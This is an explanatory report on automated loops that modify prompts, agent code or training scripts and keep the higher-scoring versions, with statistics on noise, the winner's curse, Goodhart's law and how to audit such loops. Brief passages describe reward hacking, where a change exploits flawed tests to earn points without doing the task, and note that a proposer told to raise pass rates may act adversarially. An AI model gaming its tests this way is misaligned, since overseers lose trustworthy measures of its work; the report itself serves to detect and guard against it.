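# Automated improvement loops judged only by test scores: how often they go wrong, how they fail, and how to detect it early

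## A loop whose only feedback is its test scores

An automated improvement loop is a program that repeatedly changes an AI system, tests each new version, and keeps the versions that score higher. It might change a prompt, the code around a language model, or a script that trains one. Such loops have produced real advances, and they cost little compared with paying engineers to do the same work. Their characteristic failure is that, when test scores are the only feedback, they can keep accepting changes and raising the pass rate while the system gets no better, or gets worse, at the tasks its owners care about.

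### One cycle

A *proposer*, usually a language model, writes a change. The loop applies the change to produce a *candidate*, runs the candidate on a set of tests called the *selection suite*, and compares its score with that of the *incumbent*, the current version. If the candidate wins, it becomes the new incumbent; otherwise the loop discards it. The proposer then writes the next change. The simplest rule, *greedy acceptance*, keeps any candidate that scores even slightly higher. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. It tests one hypothesis at a time, commits the change if the main metric improves on the current champion's, and otherwise reverts it.

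*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four published loops using a finer division into seven operations. *Select* picks the existing version to modify, *rollout* runs it to collect evidence, *analyze* diagnoses its failures and *mutate* writes the change. An optional *validate* step checks the proposal, *gate* admits or rejects it, and *record* archives the outcome. This division is useful because scores can affect a loop at more than one point. A loop with a lenient gate may still rely heavily on scores to select which version to modify next.

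Prompt optimisers change the least, because they edit only the prompts of a language-model system. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loop. It runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks, and a language model reads the transcripts and the grader's comments and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same batch, the loop adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set. When the budget runs out, the loop returns the prompt with the best average score on that set.

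In other loops, such as *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edits its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an older theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helped. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so this loop uses benchmark results instead. Over 80 iterations, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real code repositories, rose from 20% to 50%. The loop archives every version that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, and scores mainly influence which versions it modifies next.

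Program search works on a population of programs. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, a language model mutates the better programs and an evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, scores each one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most of them and improved on it in several.

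The fourth case is automated machine-learning research. In autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the agent edits a training script, trains the model for about five minutes, reads the validation loss, and commits the change or rolls it back (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy left it running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the changes made training 11% faster.

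### Why the suite becomes the bottleneck

Seven hundred experiments in two days is about one every four minutes. No team reviews changes at that pace, and the loop is designed so that no team has to. In ordinary engineering, a bad idea has to get past its author's doubts, a colleague's review and, later, users' complaints. The loop replaces all of these with one comparison of scores. It may also have simple filters, such as a check that the code compiles, but these miss candidates that run and do the wrong thing.

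The suite also determines what the changes aim at, because the proposer typically reads the current version's failures on the loop's own tasks and writes a change to fix them. Zhang and colleagues state that their method assumes a higher benchmark score indicates a better coding agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and found that the evaluator was the bottleneck in every category. Georgiev and colleagues list the choice of verifier among the critical components of their system.

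*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* credits the success of autoresearch to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", because the loss either went down or it did not. That is true of the measured loss, but a single comparison does not show whether the loss would go down again with another random seed or on other data.

### What a score contains

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give a notation that makes the problem easier to see. They write a candidate's score as its true performance plus an error, and split the error in two:

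score(c) = u(c) + b(c) + ε(c)

Here u is *true performance*, the expected score on the whole range of tasks the system is meant for. The random error ε changes from one run of the tests to the next, while the systematic error b recurs in every run. Chen and colleagues had a biased judge in mind, but b can also cover anything else that makes the test suite's score, averaged over many runs, differ from u.

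The gain from incumbent to candidate is then the sum of the gains in u, b and ε, and the loop receives only this sum. The sum can rise in four ways without any improvement in u.

The loop can keep a candidate because its runs happened to go well. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores therefore inflates the winning score, an effect known as the winner's curse.

The system can come to fit the particular items in the suite. A prompt may pick up a fact that only one question needs. Agrawal and colleagues print an optimised prompt that includes a worked example about the population of Madeira, which looks as if it came from a single question. The example may be harmless, and their prompts did well on questions outside the loop, but it is hard to tell a general lesson from a memorised item.

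A change can exploit a flaw in the tests and collect the points without doing the task, which is reward hacking.

Finally, abilities that the suite does not measure can decline. Wang and colleagues took sixteen agents that loops had tuned, eight on a banking benchmark and eight on a terminal benchmark, and ran them on other benchmarks. On the general-task benchmark, coverage (the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in repeated attempts) fell for seven of the eight banking agents, by a point or less. On the coding benchmark, it rose for seven of the eight terminal agents. Losses outside the suite are therefore not inevitable, and they were small in this study, but they can't be detected from the suite's own score.

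Luck contributes to ε, and the other three contribute to b. Running the same suite more times reduces ε but does not change b.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens when a proxy stands in for a goal. In the *regressional* kind, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. In the *extremal* kind, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the *causal* kind, someone acts on the system in a way that breaks the link between them, and in the *adversarial* kind, an agent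 with different goals does so.

| How the score rises | What grows | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky candidates win | ε | Regressional |
| The system fits particular items | b | Extremal, partly regressional |
| Changes exploit flawed tests | b | Causal, sometimes adversarial |
| Unmeasured abilities decline | b, while u falls | Extremal or causal, loosely |

Only the first match is exact. Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional kind as the goal plus normally distributed noise, which is the formula above without b. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about an earlier version of the scheme, objects that this is not Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure has not collapsed if it is no worse at high scores than elsewhere. In practice, if luck is the only problem, the highest scorer is still the best bet, but its score is probably too high.

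How far that reassurance goes depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge merits, and among the top scorers a higher measure goes with a lower goal value. Luck in a pass rate over many tests is close to normally distributed, so it falls under the first case. Exploits are more worrying because one flaw in a grader can let a candidate pass dozens of tests, and a search for the highest score will then tend to find the candidates that use it.

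Fitting to test items resembles the extremal kind because Manheim and Garrabrant include in that kind relationships inferred from too few observations. A hundred tests may rank ordinary systems well but be a poor guide to a system that hundreds of rounds have shaped around those tests. Fitting to items could equally be called selection on noise, since the choice of those hundred tests was partly chance.

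Exploits fit the causal kind through what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes grades, which raises the measure without improving what students learn. The adversarial kind requires an agent with its own goals, so a random edit that happens to find a loophole does not qualify. A language model instructed to raise the pass rate comes closer, and resembles their "cobra effect", named after the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which applied the four kinds to learned scoring models, set the adversarial kind aside because the models it studied were too weak for such strategies. That reason is hard to apply to the much stronger models that write the changes in 2026.

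The decline of unmeasured abilities fits Manheim and Garrabrant's kinds least well. Among ordinary systems, tested and untested abilities tend to rise together because both depend on general capability, and optimising the tested ones directly can break that link. This partly resembles both the extremal and the causal kinds, but neither requires the goal to get worse, whereas here a trade-off makes it worse. Manheim and Garrabrant say the kinds often occur together, so sorting a failure into exactly one is seldom worth much effort.

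### Standard error and paired comparison

Of the four, luck is the one that simple arithmetic can size in advance. The *standard error* of a pass rate is the typical distance between the rate on one set of tests and the long-run rate on tests of the same kind. For n independent tests and a pass rate p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose an incumbent passes 60 tests out of 100 and a candidate passes 64. Each rate has a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the two had taken different tests, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squares, about 6.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the gain would be 4 points, plus or minus 13.

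They took the same tests, though, and a *paired comparison* uses this. Most items tell us nothing about which version is better, because both pass or both fail. The evidence lies in the *discordant items*, which one version passes and the other fails. Say the candidate passes 7 tests that the incumbent failed, and fails 3 that the incumbent passed. With d discordant items and a net gain of g tests, the standard error of the difference is

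SE = √(d − g²/n)/n

which here is 3.1 points, less than half the unpaired figure. The interval still runs from about −2 to +10. Another way to see the weakness of the evidence is that a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses 17% of the time. Had the same net gain come from 22 tests won and 18 lost, the standard error would have been 6.3 points; from 4 won and none lost, 2.0. A log that records only the two totals throws this information away.

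Greedy acceptance keeps the candidate in all of these cases. If a change has no effect and ten items flip at random, it will gain more correct answers than it loses 38% of the time. Keeping it would be a *false acceptance*, which means keeping a change whose true effect is zero or negative.

Random error in test scores has two sources: a language model may answer the same question differently on each attempt, and the suite is only one sample of the questions it might have contained. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the first kind of error, so even two systems that never vary their answers could change places on a fresh set of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference must be to be significant at the 5% level on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions. For a typical pair of models near 50%, the threshold is 11 points without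 pairing their results by question, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated answers. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, on SWE-bench, the error from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the error from varying answers. An incumbent and its candidate replacement are usually closely related too, so repeated runs should help a loop considerably.

All this assumes that the tests are independent. When they come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the real standard error can be much larger than an estimate that assumes independence. Miller measured a case where it was three times as large.

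In practice, test suites are often small. When Wang and colleagues built their own loop, it accepted any higher score on the banking tasks, based on 20 tests run once each. Each test was worth five points, and at a 30% pass rate the standard error of a single score is about ten points. That much noise makes false acceptances likely. The loop's final agents still beat their starting versions by 3.5 to 7.9 points over eight runs of the full benchmarks, though those benchmarks included the tasks the loop had used.

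### Two base rates

A *base rate* is how often something happens across comparable cases. Two base rates are easy to confuse here: the share of proposed changes that truly help, and the share of whole runs whose gains hold up on tasks not used to choose the changes.

Loops report neither directly. What they report is the share of proposals they accepted. *TDAD* (2026) describes a loop that improved a coding tool by testing each change on 5 to 25 benchmark tasks. It accepted 4 of 15 changes, or 27%, while the share of tasks solved rose from 12% to 60%. A rise of that size is unlikely to be all luck, and the largest single contribution came from the first change, which cut the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20. The 27% is still not the share that helped. If h is the share of proposals that help, s the chance that a helpful one passes the gate, and f the chance that any other one does,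 then

share accepted = h·s + (1 − h)·f

If f is 38%, as in the coin-toss example, a loop would accept more than a third of its proposals even if none of them helped.

How often a whole run helps can't be inferred from how often a single change does. In Karpathy's run, about 3% of the experiments yielded a change worth keeping, yet those 20 changes together sped up a larger model. Conversely, one harmful change can cancel the gains from several good ones. Wang and colleagues provide a rare count over comparable runs, in which average success on test tasks that the loop had not used rose in 10 of 16. Sixteen coin tosses give ten or more heads 23% of the time, so the total alone is weak evidence that such loops usually help. However, the two methods that focus on engineering the agent's implementation improved in seven of eight runs, compared with three of eight for the two that turn feedback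 into reusable lessons.

Counts of this kind are scarce because few researchers run a loop more than once and check the results. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 60% of the studies, the researchers tested the final system on tasks that had not been used for selection. They ran a test of this kind on two or more complete reruns of the loop in only 22%.

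## Estimating how often a proposed change helps

What an accepted change is worth depends on how many helpful proposals there were to find. Let h again be the share of proposals that help, s the chance that the loop accepts a helpful one, and f the chance that it accepts any other. Among the changes the loop accepts,

share that truly help = h·s / (h·s + (1 − h)·f)

A larger test suite raises s and lowers f but doesn't change h, which depends on the proposer and on how good the current version already is.

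### A worked example

Suppose a proposer writes 100 changes, of which 10 raise true performance by 2 points and 90 lower it by 2 points. The loop tests each change on a fresh suite of 100 items, and the candidate and incumbent score differently on 10% of them. The formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the measured gain.

A change worth +2 points will register a gain 74% of the time, and a change worth −2 will register one 26% of the time. Greedy acceptance therefore keeps about 7 of the 10 helpful changes and 24 of the 90 harmful ones. That makes 31 accepted changes, of which 24% are real improvements. The average accepted change raised the measured score by 2.3 points and lowered true performance by about 1. (These figures use a normal approximation. An exact count that treats ties as rejections gives about 26 accepted changes, 26% of them real.)

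With 1,000 items the standard error drops to 1 point. The loop then keeps nearly all the helpful changes and only 2 of the harmful ones, so 83% of its 12 accepted changes are real and the average one adds 1.3 points. The same arithmetic gives the share of real improvements at other base rates:

| Proposals that help | 100 items | 300 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 25% | 70% |
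| 10% | 24% | 41% | 83% |
| 25% | 48% | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 74% | 86% | 98% |

Gains and losses are the same size in this example, so accepted changes have no net effect on average when h equals f. That happens at a base rate of 26% with 100 items, 14% with 300 and 2% with 1,000. If one proposal in ten helps, greedy acceptance needs about 400 items to avoid making the system worse on average.

### Scoring every proposal on held-out tests

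Finding the base rate requires measuring rejected proposals as well as accepted ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, did this for loops in which a language model rewrites an instruction. In each round, the model received the current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four rewrites. The loop scored these on a selection suite of 256 items. Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items to estimate its effect, with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

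The experiments used three tasks. In TREC, the model classifies questions into 50 types according to the kind of answer required. In Banking77, it classifies bank customers' messages into 77 intents. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. All the models came from the open Qwen family, and the starting instruction was a single sentence such as "Classify the question."

The table shows the share of rewrites that beat their incumbent on the held-out items, separately for the first round and for all later rounds. The 1.5B model appears twice on two tasks because Hu and Tang repeated those runs with different inference software.

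| Proposer | TREC | Banking77 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, for itself | 100%, then 8% | 0%, then 4% | 0%, then 39% |
| 1.5B, repeat | 75%, then 20% | 25%, then 26% | not run |
| 7B, for itself | 100%, then 15% | 25%, then 38% | not run |
| 14B, for the 1.5B | 75%, then 9% | 25%, then 20% | 50%, then 20% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, for itself | 100%, then 7% | 100%, then 20% | not run |

The first rewrite of a bare instruction often helps, but not reliably. It nearly always helped on TREC, but on Banking77 it helped consistently only with the newest model. Each of these first-round results is based on at most eight rewrites. In later rounds, 4 to 39% of rewrites helped, and the average effect was negative in every setting, from −0.2 to −13.5 points.

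The highest of the later figures are less informative than they seem. On Banking77, the true effects of the 7B model's rewrites were spread only 0.6 points around an average of −0.2, so the 38% success rate mostly reflects which negligible effects happened to fall above zero. On GSM8K, rerunning an identical instruction could change the result on about 9% of the items, so some of the apparent successes are probably noise.

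A one-sentence instruction leaves a lot to fix, and most teams will start with a better one. Hu and Tang therefore restarted Qwen3.5-4B from the final instruction of one of its earlier runs, which scored about 64% on TREC and 65% on Banking77. From there, 5% of the TREC rewrites helped, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% helped, but only 5% raised the score by more than 2 points. Each figure comes from a single ten-round run, so 5% means about two rewrites in forty, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 17%.

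Hu and Tang also replayed individual greedy decisions on freshly drawn items, which tests the kind of calculation in the worked example. With 16 items, the average decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. With 32 items, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero, and with 128, the average decision raised accuracy by 0.50 points.

Whole runs can turn out better than this suggests. Loops usually reuse one test suite, and a current version that got a lucky score on that suite is harder to beat, which may keep out some harmful changes and some good ones. Early gains can also outweigh later mistakes. Greedy runs with the 1.5B model on TREC still ended 14 to 24 points above the starting instruction on held-out items, although the loops' own scores overstated the gains when the suite was small.

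### Why the rate falls as the system improves

In the runs on Hu and Tang's main software, the share of rewrites that helped fell from 50% in the first round to 16% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that helped by more than 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%.

Proposed changes would help somewhat less often over time even if the proposer never got worse, because each new candidate has to beat the best earlier one. If rewrites were independent draws of varying quality, the k-th would beat all its predecessors with probability 1/k. With four rewrites a round, that chance is between 1% and 2.5% in rounds 11 to 20. Real rewrites start from the current best version and should do somewhat better than independent draws, but they also have to beat the best earlier candidate.

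A better incumbent also leaves a rewrite fewer failures to repair and more passes to break. Suppose the incumbent passes a share p of the items, and a rewrite repairs a fraction r of its failures while breaking a fraction b of its passes. The pass rate then changes by (1 − p)·r − p·b, which is positive only if r/b exceeds p/(1 − p). For the rewrite to help, r must be more than a quarter of b at a pass rate of 20%, almost twice b at 65%, and more than nine times b at 90%.

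A loop can make each easy repair only once. Hu and Tang hand-wrote a TREC instruction that simply defined all 50 labels, which raised the 7B model's score from 37% to 55%. The first rewrite to add such definitions can produce most of that gain, so later gains have to come from other changes.

The same decline occurs in autoresearch loops, which edit training code rather than prompts. *Rehearse* (2026) found that late in a run, most training jobs test changes that the loop then reverts, and the few successful changes bring smaller gains than early ones. The agent also became less reliable at predicting which experiment was likely to work before running it.

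Stronger proposers hardly changed how often later rewrites helped in Hu and Tang's runs. When the 14B model wrote instructions for the 1.5B model, 9% of later rewrites helped on TREC and 20% on Banking77, both within the range that the 1.5B model achieved alone. On GSM8K the rate was lower, at 20% compared with 39% for the 1.5B model alone. The first gains were larger, however. The 14B model's first TREC rewrites added 10 points on average, compared with 5 to 7 for the 1.5B model's own, and complete runs ended 26 to 33 points up. All these proposers are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and none of the tasks involved agents or code, so it is uncertain whether a leading model editing an agent's code would sustain a higher rate.

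Weak evidence from industry suggests that the set-up around the proposer matters. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a loop that tunes large ranking models. Its first version kept 10 of 64 changes on one model and 5 of 43 on another. After a redesign, it kept 325 of 1,097 on the first model, raising the acceptance rate from 16% to 30%, while the share of malformed output fell from 34% to 1%. If 34% of the original 64 changes were malformed, removing them would by itself have raised acceptance to about 24%. These are only acceptance rates, though, and the first version's gains did not reliably carry over to real users, because its metric gave too much weight to results that were trivially easy to predict.

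### Success rates in online experiments

Technology companies have a much longer record of testing changes one at a time. In an A/B test, a company shows the current product to one random group of users and a changed version to another, then compares how the groups behave. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected published success rates: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search. They used the same formula for real and false wins to calculate that, at a success rate of 10%, 22% of statistically significant wins are false if the tests have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If that chance is 20%, 53% of the wins are false.

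Other sources report similar rates. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that about two-thirds of promising ideas fail to improve their target metric, and that 80 to 90% fail in heavily optimised products such as search engines. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* gives a win rate of about 12% for the two parts of the company that run most of its experiments. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a rough check on Airbnb's 8%. Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments, which raised conversion by 6% in total. The average success added 0.3%, which implies about 20 successes, or 8% of the experiments.

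Published wins may still overstate how much the changes help. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large replications of changes with claimed benefits. Only two showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and one in the opposite direction.

The comparison with improvement loops holds best for the trend that success is rarer in products people have already optimised for years. Spotify's explanation, which is close to the arithmetic of repairs and breakages, is that improving a mature product takes a great idea and flawless execution, while a bug is enough to make it worse.

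The levels are harder to compare because the two fields count differently. A company usually counts a success when a test shows a statistically significant gain, and tests at the large search engines commonly include over a million users. Hu and Tang count any rewrite with a positive held-out effect. If only gains above 1.8 points count, their late rounds succeeded 2.3% of the time, well below any of the companies' rates. Spotify's figure is also hard to compare because it includes infrastructure changes that nobody expected to benefit users.

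Failed changes also differ in how much harm they do. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* covers 2,766 website experiments and estimates that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. Harm was more common at Microsoft, where roughly a third of ideas helped, a third did nothing measurable and a third did harm (Dmitriev and Kohavi, 2016). But online effects are typically below 1%, whereas many of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's runs lowered the score by several points. A false acceptance in a loop can therefore do much more damage than a false win on a website. A team with no data of its own could reasonably assume that 10% of changes help, or fewer if the current version is already good, but it should replace that guess with a measurement.

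### Measuring the rate in a pilot run

The loop's own acceptance rate gives an unreliable estimate of h. If a is the share of proposals accepted, rearranging the formula for a gives h = (a − f)/(s − f). In the worked example with 100 items, the number of accepted changes typically varies by four or five by chance, which shifts the estimate of h by about 9 percentage points around a true value of 10%. The values of s and f also drift when the suite is reused. In Hu and Tang's runs, the share of candidates that registered a gain on the selection suite fell from 61% to 1.7%, far more steeply than the share that helped on held-out items.

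A pilot that scores every proposal on separate tests avoids both problems:

1. Use the proposer, the prompts and the task that the real loop will use, and start from an incumbent of the same quality. When Hu and Tang set an acceptance threshold from pilot data, it carried over fairly well to another model on the same task but poorly to another task.
2. Decide beforehand what counts as a proposal. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a language model proposed 11,580 edits to its own weights, and 69% were invalid. The loop kept 12% of the valid edits, which is less than 4% of all the proposals.
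3. Collect about 60 proposals and score all of them, including those the loop rejects, on an *audit set*, meaning tests that play no part in choosing changes. Use several hundred items and store the result for each one. Keep the opening round separate from later rounds.
4. Calculate each proposal's paired gain over its incumbent. Call the average gain μ. Then take the variance of the gains, subtract the part due to noise, and call the square root of what remains σ. This is the spread of the true effects.
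5. If the true effects are roughly normally distributed, the share of proposals that help is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The share that help by more than δ points is Φ((μ − δ)/σ).

The fourth step should subtract only the variance from error that the candidates do not share. Candidates in one round are compared with the same incumbent on the same items, so part of their error is shared. That part moves all the gains up or down together and does not add to their spread. In Hu and Tang's data, the unshared part was roughly half of the total noise variance. The total is close to the share of discordant items divided by the number of items. Their pilot estimates subtracted the total, which they later identified as too much.

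*Rewarding Noise* (2026) applies a similar model to product tests at Amazon and estimates the spread of true effects by maximum likelihood. One of its estimates was imprecise because the noise was large relative to the effects, and a small pilot has the same problem.

For example, suppose 60 rewrites of one incumbent, scored on 600 items with 10% discordant, have an average gain of −2 points and a standard deviation of 2.2. Subtracting half the noise variance, 0.83 squared points, from the observed variance of 4.84 leaves 4.0, so σ is 2 points and the estimated share of helpful rewrites is Φ(−1), or 16%. About 7% would help by more than 1 point. The shared error has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and shifting μ down or up by that much changes the 16% estimate to 7% or 29%. With only 100 audit items, the shared error would be 2.2 points, enough to hide that most of the rewrites do harm.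 Counting positive results would also mislead in that case, since random error alone would be expected to raise their share to about 25%.

This pilot takes 36,000 test runs, plus 600 for the incumbent. That requires little compute for one-line classification but a lot for an agent that spends ten minutes on each item. If the budget is too small, testing fewer proposals usually does less harm than using fewer items, because extra proposals do not reduce the shared error.

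The normal curve can also fit the gains badly. Hu and Tang found occasional catastrophic rewrites, which raise σ and lower μ, so plotting the gains and counting those beyond 2 points in each direction helps. The pilot's h, its typical effect sizes and the planned suite size then go into the formula for the share of accepted changes that truly help. A rate measured at the start of a run will be too high once the incumbent has improved, so a long run needs a second pilot from the later version.

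## Calculating how much gain selection alone produces

A pilot estimates how good the proposals are. Once the loop starts keeping the highest-scoring proposals, its score overstates their true quality. In simple cases, we can calculate by how much with basic algebra.

### The best of K candidates

Suppose the proposer writes K candidates in one round, and the loop scores all of them and the incumbent on the same n items. Hu and Tang model the measured gain of candidate k as

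measured gain = Δₖ + C + ηₖ

Δₖ is candidate k's true gain, C is the error that all the candidates share, and ηₖ is candidate k's own error. The true gains are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, as in the pilot. The candidates' own errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation e. All the terms are independent.

C shifts every candidate equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The winner is the candidate with the highest Δₖ + ηₖ, a sum whose standard deviation is √(σ² + e²). Let m(K) be the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The winner's measured gain therefore exceeds the round's mean by m(K)·√(σ² + e²) on average.

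Only part of that advantage is real. A candidate stands out through a mixture of merit, with variance σ², and luck, with variance e², and on average each contributes in proportion to its variance. The real share is the *shrinkage factor*,

w = σ² / (σ² + e²)

Multiplying a measured advantage over the round's mean by w gives the expected true advantage. Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the superiority of selected parents will show up in their offspring. The part that disappears is the winner's curse:

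overstatement = (1 − w) · m(K) · √(σ² + e²)

In the pilot example, the rewrites have an average true effect of −2 points and a spread of 2 points. On 100 items, with 10% discordant, the candidates' own error is about 2.2 points, so w is 4/9, or 0.44. The best of four rewrites measures 3.1 points above the round's mean, and 1.4 of those points are real. Since the mean is −2, the typical winner shows a gain of 1.1 points but makes the system 0.6 points worse. With 1,000 items, w rises to 0.89 and the overstatement falls from 1.7 points to 0.2.

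Writing more candidates increases both the winner's true quality and how much luck inflates its score. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates tested on the same 100 items is truly 0.4 points better than the incumbent, but it scores 3.3 points higher.

With one candidate the formula gives no overstatement. A small experiment in *Third Eye* (2026) fits this pattern, where the bias from selecting and scoring on the same outcome rose from zero with one candidate to 2.09 points with three. But the overstatement is zero only before the loop decides whether to accept the candidate. A single candidate whose true effect is a loss of one standard error registers a gain 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 3.2 points, the average measured gain in those cases is 1.7 points, although the change actually lowers performance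 by 3.2 points.

### How well shrinkage works

Hu and Tang tested the formula by picking each round's best rewrite on one set of items and measuring it again on others. With 16 items, the best rewrites kept between 1% and 51% of their measured advantage, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and suites of 8 to 256 items, the formula's predictions of that share were off by 6 percentage points on average. The formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous, because it assumes a normal curve, which underestimates how often such cases occur.

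A loop can estimate w from its own logs. The variance of the measured gains within a round estimates σ² + e². If two candidates typically disagree on a share q of the items, e² is about q/(2n). At 16 items, Hu and Tang used estimates of this kind to shrink the winners' average advantage, which brought it within 0.6 points of the held-out value. Without shrinkage, it was 5.0 points off. But an estimate of w from a single run is rough, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

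The correction is less dependable over a whole run. In 151 runs with 16 items, shrinking every accepted gain cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7, but under greedy acceptance the errors for individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage compares candidates with one another, so it can't remove luck that they all share, and this luck builds up when the loop keeps using the same suite.

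### A run in which nothing can help

Chen and colleagues work out what would happen in a *null run*, where no change can help. A loop scores the starting system and then N proposals on one fixed suite, accepting each proposal that beats the incumbent's score. Every version has the same true performance, so the scores differ only by luck.

Under this rule the incumbent is always the highest scorer so far. The i-th proposal wins only if its score is the highest of i + 1 scores, and each of those is equally likely to be the highest, so its chance is 1/(i + 1). Adding up the chances gives

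expected acceptances = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

That is 2.9 acceptances for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. The final system has the highest of N + 1 scores, while the starting system's error averages zero. With normal errors of standard deviation e,

expected false gain = e · m(N + 1)

For 99 proposals, the expected gain from selection alone is 2.51 standard errors. An audit set whose errors average zero for every version would show an expected gain of zero. Twenty-five rounds of four candidates inflate the score as much as 100 rounds of one, because the inflation depends on the total number of candidates.

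On 100 items at a 50% pass rate, one score has a standard error of 5 points. If the versions' errors were independent, 99 worthless proposals would raise the score by about 12.5 points. But versions of one system usually agree on most items. If any two differ on 10% of them, the paired standard error is 3.2 points, as in the earlier worked example. Dividing by √2 gives each version's share, 2.2 points, which makes the false gain about 5.6 points.

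The result depends on several assumptions:

- The errors are independent and equally variable. A common error added to every score changes nothing, but if the versions' errors are identical, nothing ever wins.
- No two scores tie. Scores on 100 items are whole numbers, and rejecting ties brings the 4.2 acceptances down to roughly 3 when versions differ on 10% of items.
- Every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system. Harmful proposals win less often and produce a smaller false gain.
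- The proposer does not learn the items. A proposer that reads failures from the suite can fit them and produce a larger one.

The number of accepted changes gives a quick check on a finished log. Karpathy's autoresearch run found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments, where a null run would average about 6, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Luck alone is a poor explanation for that many. The TDAD loop accepted 4 of 15 changes, where a null run would average 2.4, so its count is little evidence of progress. The size of its score increase is stronger evidence.

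### What happened with real rewrites

Hu and Tang's main experiment shows how closely real loops resemble the null run. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in writing before the first run, and ran each setting with eight random seeds. The proposer's failure examples came from a separate pool, so a larger suite changed only the scoring. The table shows results for greedy acceptance after 20 rounds, in points. "True gain" is the gain on 600 held-out items, and "gap" is the final suite score minus held-out accuracy.

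| Model and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This decrease in the gap was statistically significant everywhere except on Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. Banking77 also comes closest to a pure null run. With 16 items, the loops' scores rose by 12.5 points, but the final instructions were slightly worse than the starting one.

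The larger suite also led to better instructions on TREC in 15 of the 16 pairs of runs, but the difference on GSM8K was too small to distinguish from zero. A more accurate suite helps a loop select good rewrites, but GSM8K, unlike TREC, probably had few large improvements to find. No tested combination of suite size and acceptance rule gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K.

These results allow a rough test of the null formula. In the second half of the runs, the average overstatement across the four settings was 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. By then a loop had typically scored about 60 rewrites. If two versions differ on 10% of items, a plausible middle value for these tasks, the formula gives 13, 6.5 and 3 points. The agreement at the smaller sizes may be partly luck, since the 10% is a guess and many of the rewrites were harmful. At 256 items the formula is too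 high, probably because most harmful rewrites score too low on a suite that large to be selected by chance.

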